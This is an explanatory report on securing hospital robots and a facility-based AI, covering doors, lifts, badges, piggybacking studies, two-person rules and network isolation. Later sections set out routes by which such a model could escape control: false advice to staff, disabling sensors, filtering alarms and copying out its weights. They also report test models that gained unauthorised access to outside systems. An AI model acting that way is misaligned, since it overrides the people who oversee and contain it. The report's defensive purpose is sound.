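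Both standards are designed to protect people who get too close to a machine. The Machine Design article describes a safeguarded cell as one that protects people from risks, and TÜV Rheinland's guide discusses hazards and collisions. Neither publication describes a machine that tries to get out. The ELE Times review notes that ISO 10218 contains only limited information on cyber security, which a working group is trying to supplement. A hospital worried about an intruder taking over its robot will therefore need other guidance.

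### Humanoid robots and their cages

A wall can keep a robot out of a room without a sensor, power supply or map. A 150-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 170 joules of energy, roughly as much as a 17-kilogram weight dropped one metre, so a solid partition should stop it. A cage around the robot protects every other room in the building at once, but a delivery robot can't do its job inside one.

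Humanoid robots in factories can often work in a fixed place, and some still work behind barriers. Mint reports that Agility Robotics' humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Manufacturers say they know of nobody whom a humanoid has killed or seriously hurt. But some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), and a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. An ISO panel is working on a standard for robots that can lose their stability and expects to publish it by mid-2028.

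In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by moving out of the way, standing still or sitting down. Sitting down is a sensible way to deal with the risk of falling. These capabilities are the company's own claims, and a promotional video can't show how often the robot fails to detect someone.

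*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) predicts that humanoids will leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, and says the standards are nowhere near ready. If this forecast and the one for the stability standard are both right, uncaged humanoids will arrive slightly before the standard. Research also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cyber security or standards.

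A cage confines a robot as well as protecting people from it. The debate about cages is mostly about whether robots can avoid hurting people without them, but sensors that detect people don't confine the robot. A hospital that used a humanoid outside a cage would have to rely on other barriers to keep it out of restricted areas, such as the lock on the server room door.

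## Doors, lifts and badges, and the people who hold doors open

A lock on the server room door keeps the hospital robot out only while the door stays shut. The building's electronics may open the door when the robot or the fleet server requests it, or a person may hold it open. Technical manuals describe the electronics in some detail. The evidence about people comes from two small experiments with remotely controlled robots and a 1990s US airport audit in which human investigators tried to enter secure areas.

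### From a request to an open door

Suppose the robot reaches the laboratory at 10:05 with a tray of samples. A well-designed system would go through four steps:

1. The robot's badge, or a message from the fleet server, tells the access system which robot needs which door.
2. The access system checks that the request really comes from that robot, that the robot may use this door, and that it may do so at this time.
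3. If the request passes, the system releases the lock and, on an automatic door, starts the motor.
4. Sensors report that the door has opened, that the robot has gone through and that the door has closed. The system logs the whole sequence.

The Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) publishes a manual for Open-RMF, free software that lets robots from different makers share a building. According to OSRF's *Doors*, the programs that manage each fleet send their requests to another program, the door adapter. The adapter tracks the door's state and passes on only requests that won't obstruct a robot or close the door on it. Another program, which the installer customizes for that make of door, then operates the motor. If anything sends the door a command directly, the adapter reverses it.

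These checks prevent accidents and disruption, but they don't establish whether the robot is allowed in the room. The manual page describes no test of the robot's identity, so the building's access control system has to provide one. TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration*, which documents an Open-RMF installation in a library, describes five doors, each with a control box connected to its opening mechanism, motion sensor and card system. A hospital with similar boxes should find out whether a robot's request has to satisfy the card system's rules or bypasses them and starts the motor.

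*Interoperability Interest Group January 4, 2024*, a notice for a developers' meeting, lists as an open question how messages of this kind should identify each participant uniquely. A unique name would distinguish two robots in the log, but another program could send the same name, so the access system also needs proof of identity, such as a digital signature that only the named robot can produce.

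In the library, an open command keeps the door open until another command closes it, and a box that has lost its connection ignores all requests. A box that fails just after opening a door may therefore leave it open until someone comes. ONVIF's *DoorControl Service Spec*, from an industry group that publishes common interfaces for security equipment, defines two features that would suit a server room better. "Momentary access" opens the door briefly, as if someone had presented a valid card, and an alarm goes off if someone forces the door or holds it open too long.

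Even a normal passage leaves time for someone to follow. Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres long, slows to 0.5 metres per second, and needs the door open from one metre before the doorway until its back end is one metre beyond it. The door must stay open for

t = (1 + 0.8 + 1) / 0.5 = 5.6 seconds

A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 8.4 metres in that time, so anyone within about eight metres could walk in behind the robot.

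The library's sensors confirm that a door is fully open or fully closed, but not what went through it. A log based on them would look the same if the robot went in alone, if a person followed it, or if the robot never moved. A sensor just inside the room would provide the missing information, and it could also show that a robot is lost. If the robot's map shows it at the pharmacy when it is really outside the server room, the pharmacy door will open and the sensor will detect nothing coming through.

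### A badge, a server or an escort's key

A hospital can give the robot its own badge, let the fleet server request that doors open for it, or have an escort open them. The table compares what happens under each arrangement.

| Situation | Badge on the robot | Request from the fleet server | Door that only the escort can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is lost and stops at the wrong door | The door stays shut unless the badge covers it | The door on the robot's map opens, and the one in front of it stays shut | The door stays shut unless the escort is also mistaken |
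| An intruder controls the robot | Every door on the badge will open | Doors on the robot's assigned trips will open | No door opens without the escort |
| An intruder controls the fleet server | The intruder can send the robot to any door on its badge | Every door that the server may request will open | No door opens unless the intruder deceives the escort |
| The log shows | The badge and the door | The robot, the trip and the door | The escort and the door, but perhaps not the robot |

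Giving the robot a badge is the simplest arrangement, but the badge still opens doors if someone else takes over the robot's software, because a card reader checks only that the badge is valid. The log would then show a permitted robot at a permitted door during working hours. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of security flaws in a hospital delivery robot system that could have let outsiders control the robots.

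Limiting the badge to the current trip makes it much less useful to an intruder. If a permanent badge opens 12 doors at any hour, it provides 12 × 24 = 288 door-hours of access a day. If the robot instead makes 40 trips a day, each lasting four minutes and requiring three doors, access for those trips alone comes to

40 × 3 × 4 = 480 door-minutes = 8 door-hours

or about 3% as much. An intruder could still wait for a suitable trip, and one who controls the fleet server could invent trips.

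Permanent badges also tend to outlast the need for them. Stefani (2000), an assistant inspector general at the US Department of Transportation, told Congress in *Aviation Security* that auditors had reviewed 2,586 identity badges at six airports and found 234 (9%) still active although the employees no longer needed access. One regional airline couldn't account for 22 of its 119 active badges. A hospital could make the same mistake by returning a robot to its maker for repair without deactivating its badge. A badge that expired at the end of each trip would prevent this without anyone having to remember to deactivate it.

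If the fleet server sends the requests to open doors, the robot carries nothing that can open one, but the server becomes a more attractive target. The hospital can limit the damage from an attack on the server by keeping the list of permitted doors in the separate access control system, where the fleet server can't edit it. An intruder on the fleet server could then open any door that robots use but not the server room, which isn't on the list. This also removes the common-cause failure in which one intruder changes both the robot's map and the list of doors it may open. If the hospital keeps its door controller in the server room, as the library keeps the server for its doors and lift in its network room, a robot that gets in may be within reach of the machine that controls every other door.

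An escort's key is the strongest of the three against an attack over the network, provided the lock has no network connection. According to OSRF's manual page, only automated doors can work with Open-RMF. A person could be alerted to open a manual door, but OSRF recommends against it. That advice makes sense for a laboratory that receives forty deliveries a day. But the robot never needs to enter the server room, so an ordinary hinged door with a mechanical lock is an advantage there, and the hospital should not add a motor to it for convenience.

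### Lifts, fire alarms and power cuts

A lift can take a robot to a floor where it shouldn't be, so lifts need their own limits. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* describes an arrangement like the one for doors, in which an adapter passes on only suitable requests.

The library's service lift has a mode for robots. When a request arrives, the lift first takes any passengers to the floors they have chosen. It then ignores all buttons, displays a notice about automatic transport and goes to the robot's floor. The doors stay open while the robot enters, close for the journey, then open at the destination and stay open until the next command. When the robot has finished, the lift returns to ordinary use. If a journey takes longer than two minutes, the controller goes into an error state and someone has to restart it. Staff can also disable the robot mode with a key switch.

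The library excluded the basement from robot journeys, and the control box can't send the lift there. A hospital with its server room in the basement could do the same. Then neither a robot that was confused about its floor nor an intruder who controlled only the fleet server could bring the lift to the basement through a robot request. TRL-RMF notes that the floor is easy to add by changing the box's hardware and software, so the hospital should lock the box. The exclusion also applies only in robot mode. When the lift is in ordinary use, the robot could ride down with a passenger going to the basement, or press the button with its arm.

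In a fire, letting people out takes priority. When the library's fire alarm sounds, the lift leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and keeps its doors open. A robot inside may end up on a floor that isn't on its route, where it could block the lift or drive out. The hospital needs a safe parking place on that floor and a rule for whether the robot should go there by itself or wait for staff to move it.

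Fire codes generally require people to be able to leave a room without a key, and many electronic locks release when the alarm sounds. Some also release in a power cut, because they use an electromagnet that holds the door shut only while it has power. The robot runs on a battery, so it can keep moving, and the lock on a restricted room may open just when staff are too busy to watch it. The alarm system should send a separate signal that stops each robot in the building once that robot is clear of any doorway, and a loss of mains power should do the same.

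Hospitals usually put alarms on exits meant only for emergencies, but an alarm only helps if someone responds. In the airport audit, investigators set off 25 emergency exit alarms on purpose, and security staff never responded to 10 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports* (1999). Escape doors are a particular problem for keeping a robot inside a room, such as a test laboratory, because a person must be able to push them open from inside, and a robot with an arm may be able to as well.

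### Singapore's standard and its ISO successor

Singapore has a standard for these connections, SS 713:2025. According to Singapore Standards' *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (2025), it specifies the minimum data that robots must exchange with lifts and automatic doors, hardware requirements, and safety considerations. It also covers communication during fire evacuations and power failures.

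SS 713 replaced TR 93, a technical reference from 2021. Changi General Hospital's *driving automation in and beyond healthcare* explains that the hospital's robotics centre and a local engineering firm, HOPE Technik, led the work on TR 93 so that any model of robot could use any model of lift or door. The hospital also describes RoMi-H, software that connects robots with card access, doors, lifts, fire safety systems and nurse calls. These connections let a robot react to a fire alarm without a separate device, but they also let a fault or an intruder affect more systems.

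ISO is preparing an equivalent standard, ISO 26159, *Robotics — Infrastructure for robot applications*. Part 1 will provide a framework that includes security and alarm systems, and Part 2 will cover lifts and automatic doorways. Work on Part 2 began in November 2025, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

Both SS 713 and the planned Part 2 are meant to make equipment from different companies work together. Their published scopes don't include how to decide which robot may enter which room, so a hospital could follow the standard and still open the server room to every robot it owns. Part 2 also leaves out low-energy power-assisted doors, which often have a push button for wheelchair users. The hospital robot might open one by pressing the button with its arm. If the button isn't connected to the access system, the log would contain no request.

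### A robot at the dormitory door

All these controls depend on the robot having to open the door itself. Piggybacking is entering a secured area behind an authorised person who consents to it, whereas in tailgating that person doesn't consent and may not notice. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested whether people would let a robot piggyback into student dormitories at Harvard University.

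The experiment used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, at two dormitories over several evenings in March 2016. Only people with a valid card could open the doors. Signs at every entrance discouraged piggybacking, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose what its synthesised voice said from a short list of phrases. As people approached, the robot greeted them and asked them to let it in. If they walked on, it added "Please!" The door closed too quickly for the robot to follow anyone in, so someone had to hold it open or press the wheelchair-access button.

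Booth and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three situations. In the first, the plain robot was inside and asked to be let out. In the second, it was outside and asked to be let in. In the third, it carried a clear box of cookies with the branding of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. The 72 trials involved 108 participants, 47 of them alone and the rest in groups of two to five.

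| Situation | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of help, which are the chance that people help divided by the chance that they don't. Groups' odds of helping were about 3.3 times those of individuals. If group size made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 2.4% of the time (χ² = 5.115, p = 0.024). The delivery disguise multiplied the odds of entry by 6.7, and the evidence for this effect was stronger (χ² = 10.305, p = 0.001).

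The 6.7 figure combines individuals and groups, who behaved very differently. For individuals, the raw odds of admitting the robot rose from 3/13 to 16/5, a fourteenfold increase. For groups, they rose from 10/4 to 8/2, only a 1.6-fold increase. Most groups admitted even the plain robot, so the cookies could add few admissions.

Individuals helped the robot leave about twice as often as they helped it enter, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.181). Booth and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to help in both directions. That conclusion is too strong, because 26 trials are too few to tell whether the difference was real or due to chance. The result therefore gives little guidance on whether a robot that belongs in a laboratory could get out more easily than a stranger could get in.

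Interviews afterwards suggested why the disguise worked. People who met the plain robot at the entrance often called the situation weird and couldn't tell what the robot was for. Almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies. One member of a group asked the plain robot whether it had a card to swipe. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in. Another person backed away and used a different door, and one ran to fetch the security guard.

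In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People who didn't mention a bomb helped in 51% of trials. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078), and the interview questions may have exaggerated it. Interviewers asked helpers about their concerns or hesitations, which is more likely to draw out a passing worry about a bomb than asking refusers why they had refused. The 13 cases in which people helped are still striking, even if they thought of a bomb only afterwards.

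The samples are small, so the true rates could differ a good deal from those in the table. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 7% to 43% for individuals with the plain robot and about 55% to 89% for individuals with the delivery robot. These ranges don't overlap, so the disguise seems to have had a real effect, at least on students in these dormitories.

Even the lowest rate offers little protection if the robot can keep asking. If each person who passes alone has an independent 3 in 16 chance of admitting it, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

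1 − (13/16)ⁿ

For five people this is about 65%, and for ten about 87%. The calculation assumes that nobody reports the robot. The student who ran to the guard did report it, but the guard knew about the experiment and let the student and the robot in. In a real incident, the report might have ended the attempt.

### Staff in Ghent and investigators at airports

A small study in Belgium found much the same among staff with strict orders to let nobody in. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, placed Pepper, a remotely controlled humanoid robot, near a secured entrance in Ghent. People admitted the robot in eight of 20 encounters, ignored it in eight, and challenged and refused it in four. When it carried a pizza at lunchtime, they admitted it in all of about a dozen encounters. The report is short and gives no statistical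 tests, but its findings make it harder to attribute the Harvard result to the participants being students.

People hold doors for other people too, so these rates need a human comparison. Booth and colleagues cite an airport test in which undercover agents got into restricted areas by following employees in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). The figure appears to be genuine, but the reference is wrong. It is to a half-yearly report from 2000 by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, and the relevant page gives only a total for all methods of entry, 117 successes in 173 attempts. The 71 of 75 figure appears in a 1999 Los Angeles Times article about the same audit.

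| Method of entry | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following employees | 71 | 75 | 95% |
| Vehicle gates | 7 | 43 | 16% |
| All other methods (by subtraction) | 39 | 55 | 71% |
| Total | 117 | 173 | 68% |

The audit, carried out at eight large US airports between December 1998 and April 1999, is not directly comparable with the robot experiments. The investigators followed employees through doors, and Stefani blames staff for failing to make sure that doors closed behind them as well as for failing to challenge strangers. Some of the 71 successes were therefore probably tailgating, which the Harvard robot was too slow to attempt. The investigators could also try any method that worked, while the robot had a fixed script. The difference between 95% and 19% therefore doesn't show that people are five times as suspicious of robots.

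Airport staff were also slow to challenge investigators who had already got in. The investigators boarded aircraft 117 times (coincidentally, also their number of successful entries). On 43 of those occasions, nobody was aboard to challenge them. Staff were present on the other 74, but challenged them within three minutes on only 18. If hospital staff behave similarly, a robot that gets past the server room door may have several minutes inside before anyone questions it.

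Airport security has changed a great deal since 1999, so the rates are out of date. But the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, still found weaknesses in airport access control. Its test results are classified or restricted.

### How far the results apply to the hospital robot

The people in the Harvard experiment were passers-by with no responsibility for the robot. An escort has a route to check and a duty to stop the robot, so the experiment can't show how often a trained porter would open the wrong door. It is more relevant to how other people in the corridor would behave. Even a careful porter might leave the robot for a minute to help a patient, and a nurse might then hold the server room door open for it.

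The Ghent staff are closer to hospital employees, because they worked in the building and had instructions. But the robot they met was unfamiliar, while hospital staff would know theirs. Familiarity could make people more or less likely to help a robot. At Harvard the robot was a novelty, and one student said she had helped it only to share the video. That motive should fade as robots become common, but staff who hold doors for a robot every day may do so without thinking. The hospital robot also resembles the delivery robot more than the plain one, since it does make deliveries, and it looks just as legitimate outside the server room as outside the laboratory.

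Both experiments used human operators, so they don't show that an AI system would choose to ask for help or recognise a good moment to do so. But the Harvard operator used only a few stock phrases, which a computer could play, and whether participants thought the robot was acting by itself made no significant difference (p = 0.459). This is some reason to expect people to react similarly to a robot under AI control.

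A modern language model could do better than stock phrases. If asked for a card, it could explain that its badge had failed and that a patient was waiting. The best recent evidence is indirect, because it comes from tasks in which nobody was deciding whether to open a secured door to a robot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. About three in four people at Harvard let a robot in when it carried a box of cookies, so skilful conversation may matter most where staff have learned to refuse.

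### Ways to keep people from admitting the robot

The most direct remedy is a one-at-a-time portal, a small compartment whose inner door opens only after the outer door has shut and sensors have confirmed that a single authorised person is inside. Booth and colleagues cite two patents for broadly similar equipment. A portal stops a helpful nurse from holding a door open for the robot, but the nurse could still take the robot through the compartment if the sensors didn't detect it. A scale in the floor would easily reveal a 150-kilogram robot. Portals are slow, take up space and must let people escape in a fire, and a hospital bed might not fit. They would suit the server room, which few people visit, much better than a ward.

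Visible identification is cheaper but easy to misuse. A name and a company logo made the Harvard robot more welcome, although the company didn't exist. A label that says "Hospital delivery" could do the same for a robot that is lost or under an intruder's control. Printing the robot's number and the places it may enter would be more useful, because a nurse could then see that the server room isn't among them. A sign on the server room door could also tell people not to admit robots. The signs at Harvard didn't prevent piggybacking, but they didn't mention robots. Booth and colleagues think people would probably have been less trusting if they had known of an earlier break-in by robot, though they didn't test this.

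A third remedy is a rule that only named staff may admit a robot. This gives everyone else an easy reason to refuse, and makes it harder for members of a group to assume that somebody else has checked. If robots normally open their own doors, a robot that asks to come in has a problem, so the rule can simply be to leave it outside and call the number on its side. If the laboratory door breaks down every week, however, staff will get used to holding it for the robot and may do the same elsewhere, so security also depends on prompt repairs.

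Relying on the rule alone is risky, since the staff in Ghent had strict orders too. The airport results give some reason to think testing and enforcement help. After the 1999 audit, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, ran its own tests at 79 airports, and its agents got in 56% of the time. In later rounds the rate fell to 40% at 10 airports and then 32% at 80. The rounds covered different airports, so better security may not explain the whole fall. At one airport where staff kept admitting strangers, the FAA demanded immediate action. The airport posted guards at the doors, and according to Stefani this controlled access effectively.

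A hospital could run similar tests by occasionally sending a robot, controlled by a hidden operator, to the server room door to ask passing staff to let it in. Thirty refusals in a row would suggest a true admission rate below about 10%, by the same calculation as for accident-free deliveries. The tests should include both groups and people alone, and the robot should carry its usual load, because testing without the load would make staff look more careful than they are.

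## AI systems that stay in one place and act through a building or a network

Suppose a hospital manages its robot fleet from a server in a locked room, and installs an AI model on that server to plan the robots' trips, request doors and lifts for them, and advise staff about delays. This model is a facility-based AI. The lock keeps the robots out of the server room, but it doesn't restrict the messages the model sends from inside.

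### What a locked room controls

A lock on the server room controls who can reach the machine. Physical access control is a good defence against someone plugging in a device, carrying out a drive full of data or switching off the power.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out an unusually strict version of these controls for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The draft is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The machines are kept in "Red Zones", which have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of five clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and people with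 the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort.

Maintenance visitors need an escort who understands their work, because a porter would probably miss a typed command that opens a new network connection. A NIST control requires organisations to assign staff with both access authorisation and technical competence to supervise maintenance workers who lack that authorisation. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the control in *Maintenance Personnel*.

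Most of these measures protect the AI system from people. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a form of insider threat, and they expect defences against foreign states to help against it. But their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

A locked room can make a misbehaving system harder to stop, because the power switch is inside. If the model starts sending robots to the wrong places at night, somebody has to find a person with a key, or two people if the room has a two-person rule. The hospital could put a cut-off switch for the fleet server at the security desk. The switch should cut power to that server only, because some electric locks open when they lose power.

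### Routes out of the room

The model on the fleet server can affect the world in several ways without anyone entering the server room. The table shows which of these ways each physical measure blocks.

| Route | Locked room | Escort for maintenance visitors | Cut cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside networks | Open | Open, though the escort may stop a visitor from adding a connection | Closed, if the machine has no radio or second cable |
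| Doors, lifts, alarms and other building equipment | Open | Open | Closed only if this equipment was on the cable |
| Robots | Open | Open | Closed to new instructions if the robots' radio link depends on the cable |
| Staff who act on the model's advice | Open | Open | Open while anyone can read the advice |
| Drives and devices that people carry | Closed to people without access | Closed if the escort notices | Open |

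The lock and the escort mainly affect the last row, because the model can use the other four even when every door in the hospital is shut.

Outside connections are normal for AI systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes an "access zone" that connects a data centre's computers to the wider organisation or the internet. Models may also fetch documents or query live databases before answering, and AI agents may exchange data with external systems. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the controls for power and cooling to separate work. That division is reasonable, but a command from the fleet server to a door crosses from the computing environment into the building, so the hospital needs somebody responsible for both.

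NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) groups building automation and physical access control with industrial control systems. All are programmable and detect or cause physical changes. If the fleet server can send commands to this equipment, the model doesn't need a robot to do physical harm. It could stop a lift between floors or, if the hospital has connected the cooling system too, let a medicine store get too warm. Disconnecting the hospital from the internet wouldn't prevent either, because these commands travel over the building's internal network.

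The robots let the model act in every corridor they use. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a layer of cloud services and data that connects a fleet of robots to shared models and software updates. They argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. One bad instruction from the fleet server could send four robots the wrong way at once, and a porter escorting one of them would see only that robot go wrong.

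Disconnecting the server may not stop the robots immediately. A robot that has just received the route for a four-minute trip could travel another 360 metres at 1.5 metres per second. To prevent this, the hospital should program its robots to stop whenever they lose contact with the server, but then stopped robots would block traffic during every network fault.

Advice to staff is the hardest route to close. The model might tell a technician that the server room lock is faulty and must be removed today, or that somebody has unplugged a cable by mistake. The technician has a key and a plausible reason to use it, and escort rules don't apply because the technician isn't a visitor. The best protection is to check the claim in a way that doesn't depend on the fleet server, such as trying the lock or calling whoever unplugged the cable. Hiding the advice from everyone would close the route completely,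 but it would also make the advice useless to the hospital.

### The network incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their models gained access to other organisations' computers. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under test got around controls intended to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet because a misconfiguration had left their test environments connected, and that they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

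None of this required a computer to leave its building, and stronger locks on the buildings would have made no difference. The incidents are strong evidence that keeping a system in one place isn't enough to contain it if it has a network connection.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often such things happen. Both companies were testing the models' ability to attack computer systems and had removed some of the safeguards they use for the public versions. A model that schedules hospital deliveries has a very different task. The incidents also aren't evidence against physical isolation, since these systems had a path to the internet.

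The Anthropic case is perhaps more relevant to a hospital, because it didn't require the models to break out. The people running the tests wrongly believed there was no internet access. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with a fleet server. The maker may have fitted a mobile data connection for remote support, or a contractor may have joined two networks during a repair and forgotten to separate them. An inspection of the server room should trace every cable and look for radios, and someone should test whether the server can connect to anything outside the hospital.

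### When the AI runs the doors

When an AI model controls the doors, physical access control depends on the system it is supposed to limit. The model can let a robot into the server room without human help. It could also switch off the sensor that would have detected the robot, or mark the alarm as false.

The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. US nuclear plants apply it to the operators of their two alarm stations. Under 10 CFR 73.55(i)(4)(ii)(F), neither operator can unlock a door to a protected or vital area, or change the status of a detection point (for example, by switching off a sensor), without the "knowledge and concurrence" of the operator in the other station.

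Knowledge and concurrence are separate requirements. If the hospital's system messaged the second operator only after unlocking the door, the operator would know about it but would not have agreed to it. If the operator's computer approved every request automatically, it would give agreement of a sort without the operator's knowledge.

Other parts of the rule make the second operator's agreement a stronger check. Each station must have a trained operator at all times, with no other duties that interfere with the work. Alarms must appear in both stations at once, and both operators must know how each one was resolved. The plant must record every alarm and its cause. It must also design the stations so that no single act of sabotage of the kind it has to defend against can disable both.

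Staffing two posts around the clock is expensive because it takes 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs at 40 hours each. A hospital that already has a security desk open day and night would need to add only one post.

The principle carries over to the fleet server quite easily. The hospital has a security desk and a fleet desk, where a supervisor watches the robots. It could divide control of the doors as follows.

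| Action | Who may start it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Open a permitted door for an assigned trip | Fleet server | The separate access control system, automatically |
| Add a door to the robots' permitted list | Fleet desk | Security desk |
| Unlock the server room remotely | Either desk | The other desk |
| Switch off a door sensor or an alarm | Either desk | The other desk |
| Release the exits in a fire | Fire alarm system | Nobody |

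Routine door openings don't need a guard's approval. With 40 trips a day and three doors per trip, a guard would get 120 requests, which would take 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. The hospital could spare the time, but a guard who approves 120 harmless requests a day will probably approve the next one without looking. It is better to ask the guard only about the rare requests that matter.

The model should not fill either post. If it counted as one of the operators, a single person would have to catch all its mistakes, which the rule is supposed to prevent. Using a second copy of the model would be worse, because the two copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

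Two people can also fail together. Let p₁ be the chance that the first operator approves a bad request, and p₂ the chance that the second also approves it, given that the first has. The chance that the request gets through is

P = p₁ × p₂

Suppose each of the two operators, judging independently, would approve one bad request in ten. Both would then approve one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if both rely on a message from the fleet server that a technician is waiting outside the server room, and the second operator therefore approves half the bad requests that fooled the first, both would approve one in twenty (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). A camera at the door that sends its picture straight to the security desk would restore much of the lost independence.

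Equipment can share faults too. Where Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between sites, they require at least two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the link. Similarly, the hospital gains less from a separate access control system if it has the same maker, software and administrator password as the fleet server.

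The alarm-station rule covers unlocking doors and switching off protections. An AI model that runs the doors could also do harm by locking them, for example by delaying a team on its way to a patient or keeping out the person coming to turn off the server. Another part of the nuclear regulation requires plants to let authorised people in and out quickly in an emergency, and to fit emergency exits with locks that allow a prompt escape. The hospital needs similar protection, such as a mechanical key that opens the server room regardless of the electronic controls.

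The hospital should also not apply the two-person principle where it would delay an emergency response. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring it when public safety depends on an immediate response. Nobody should have to find a second operator before opening a fire exit. One person should also be able to stop the robots or shut down the fleet server alone, because an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a late one.

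Alarms should also reach people without passing through the AI. The model could sort alarms or suggest causes, but the signal from a door sensor should go directly to the security desk. If the fleet server receives it first and passes on only what the model ranks as important, an alarm about the server room may never reach a person. The log of door openings should also be on a machine that the fleet server can't edit.

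### What isolation costs

Disconnecting the fleet server completely would avoid these problems but defeat its purpose, which is to exchange messages with robots, doors and staff. The hospital can still cut the server's internet connection and keep the internal network. The maker could then no longer diagnose faults remotely, so each repair would require a visit and an escort, and updates would have to arrive on a drive.

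Those updates can introduce security threats. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. They concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. Postponing updates isn't safe either, because it leaves known faults in place longer.

Their draft also shows how isolation restricts an AI developer's work. The protected network has no outside connections. It can extend to other sites, including remote offices, but each must meet the same building standards, which rules out working from home. Red Zones allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. On the machines with direct access to the most sensitive models, engineers can't write and run code interactively, because every program needs testing and a digital signature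 first. Training a model across several sites may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest one speculative workaround, carrying the training updates between sites once a day on physical media.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a somewhat similar facility for running models after training. The facility uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND believes such centres could be built today with proven technology, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

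A hospital could use the diode without copying the rest of the facility. If the diode carried data only from the door controller to the fleet server, the model could see which doors were open but couldn't control them. The hospital would lose the convenience of having the server open doors for the robots, which would need badges or escorts instead.

Another compromise is to keep a connection but make it slow. Thiergart and colleagues would put a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the most sensitive models. The time needed to copy a model out is

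t = 8S/B

where S is the model's size in bytes and B the limit in bits per second. With a limit of one million bits per second, a model of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. This works even if nobody detects the attempt, but it depends on the model being much larger than the output that people need from it. A model of ten gigabytes, small enough for a hospital to run on its own server, could leave in about 22 hours. And a 200-byte command to open the server room door would take less than two thousandths of a second, so a limit of this kind can't contain a model that is allowed to send commands to doors.

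## Physical access control compared with software permissions

A software permission is a rule that a program enforces by allowing or refusing each requested action. Such a program can refuse a 200-byte command from the AI model to a door, which a limit on data rates can't stop. The hospital could use software permissions to control which doors the model may open, what the robot's arm may touch and where its camera pictures may go. These rules are cheap and quick, but they run on computers that can malfunction or that an intruder can take over.

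The evidence on software permissions comes mainly from descriptions of robot software and one simulation of an AI-driven robot. None of these studies compared software permissions with a locked door or an escort on the same robot, so that comparison relies on reasoning.

### How robot software refuses a command

In ROS 2, the open-source robot software with the keepout filter, a robot runs many small programs, called nodes, at once. One node reads the laser scanner, another plans the route and another turns the wheels. They exchange messages over named channels called topics. To move the robot, a node sends a speed on a topic called "cmd_vel", and the node that turns the wheels follows it.

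By default, the wheels will follow almost any sender. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, explain that the messaging system beneath ROS 2 lets any program on the network join without proving its identity. Someone who connected a laptop to the hospital's robot network could then drive the robot. SROS2 is their set of tools for switching on the system's security features, which *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) divides into three parts:

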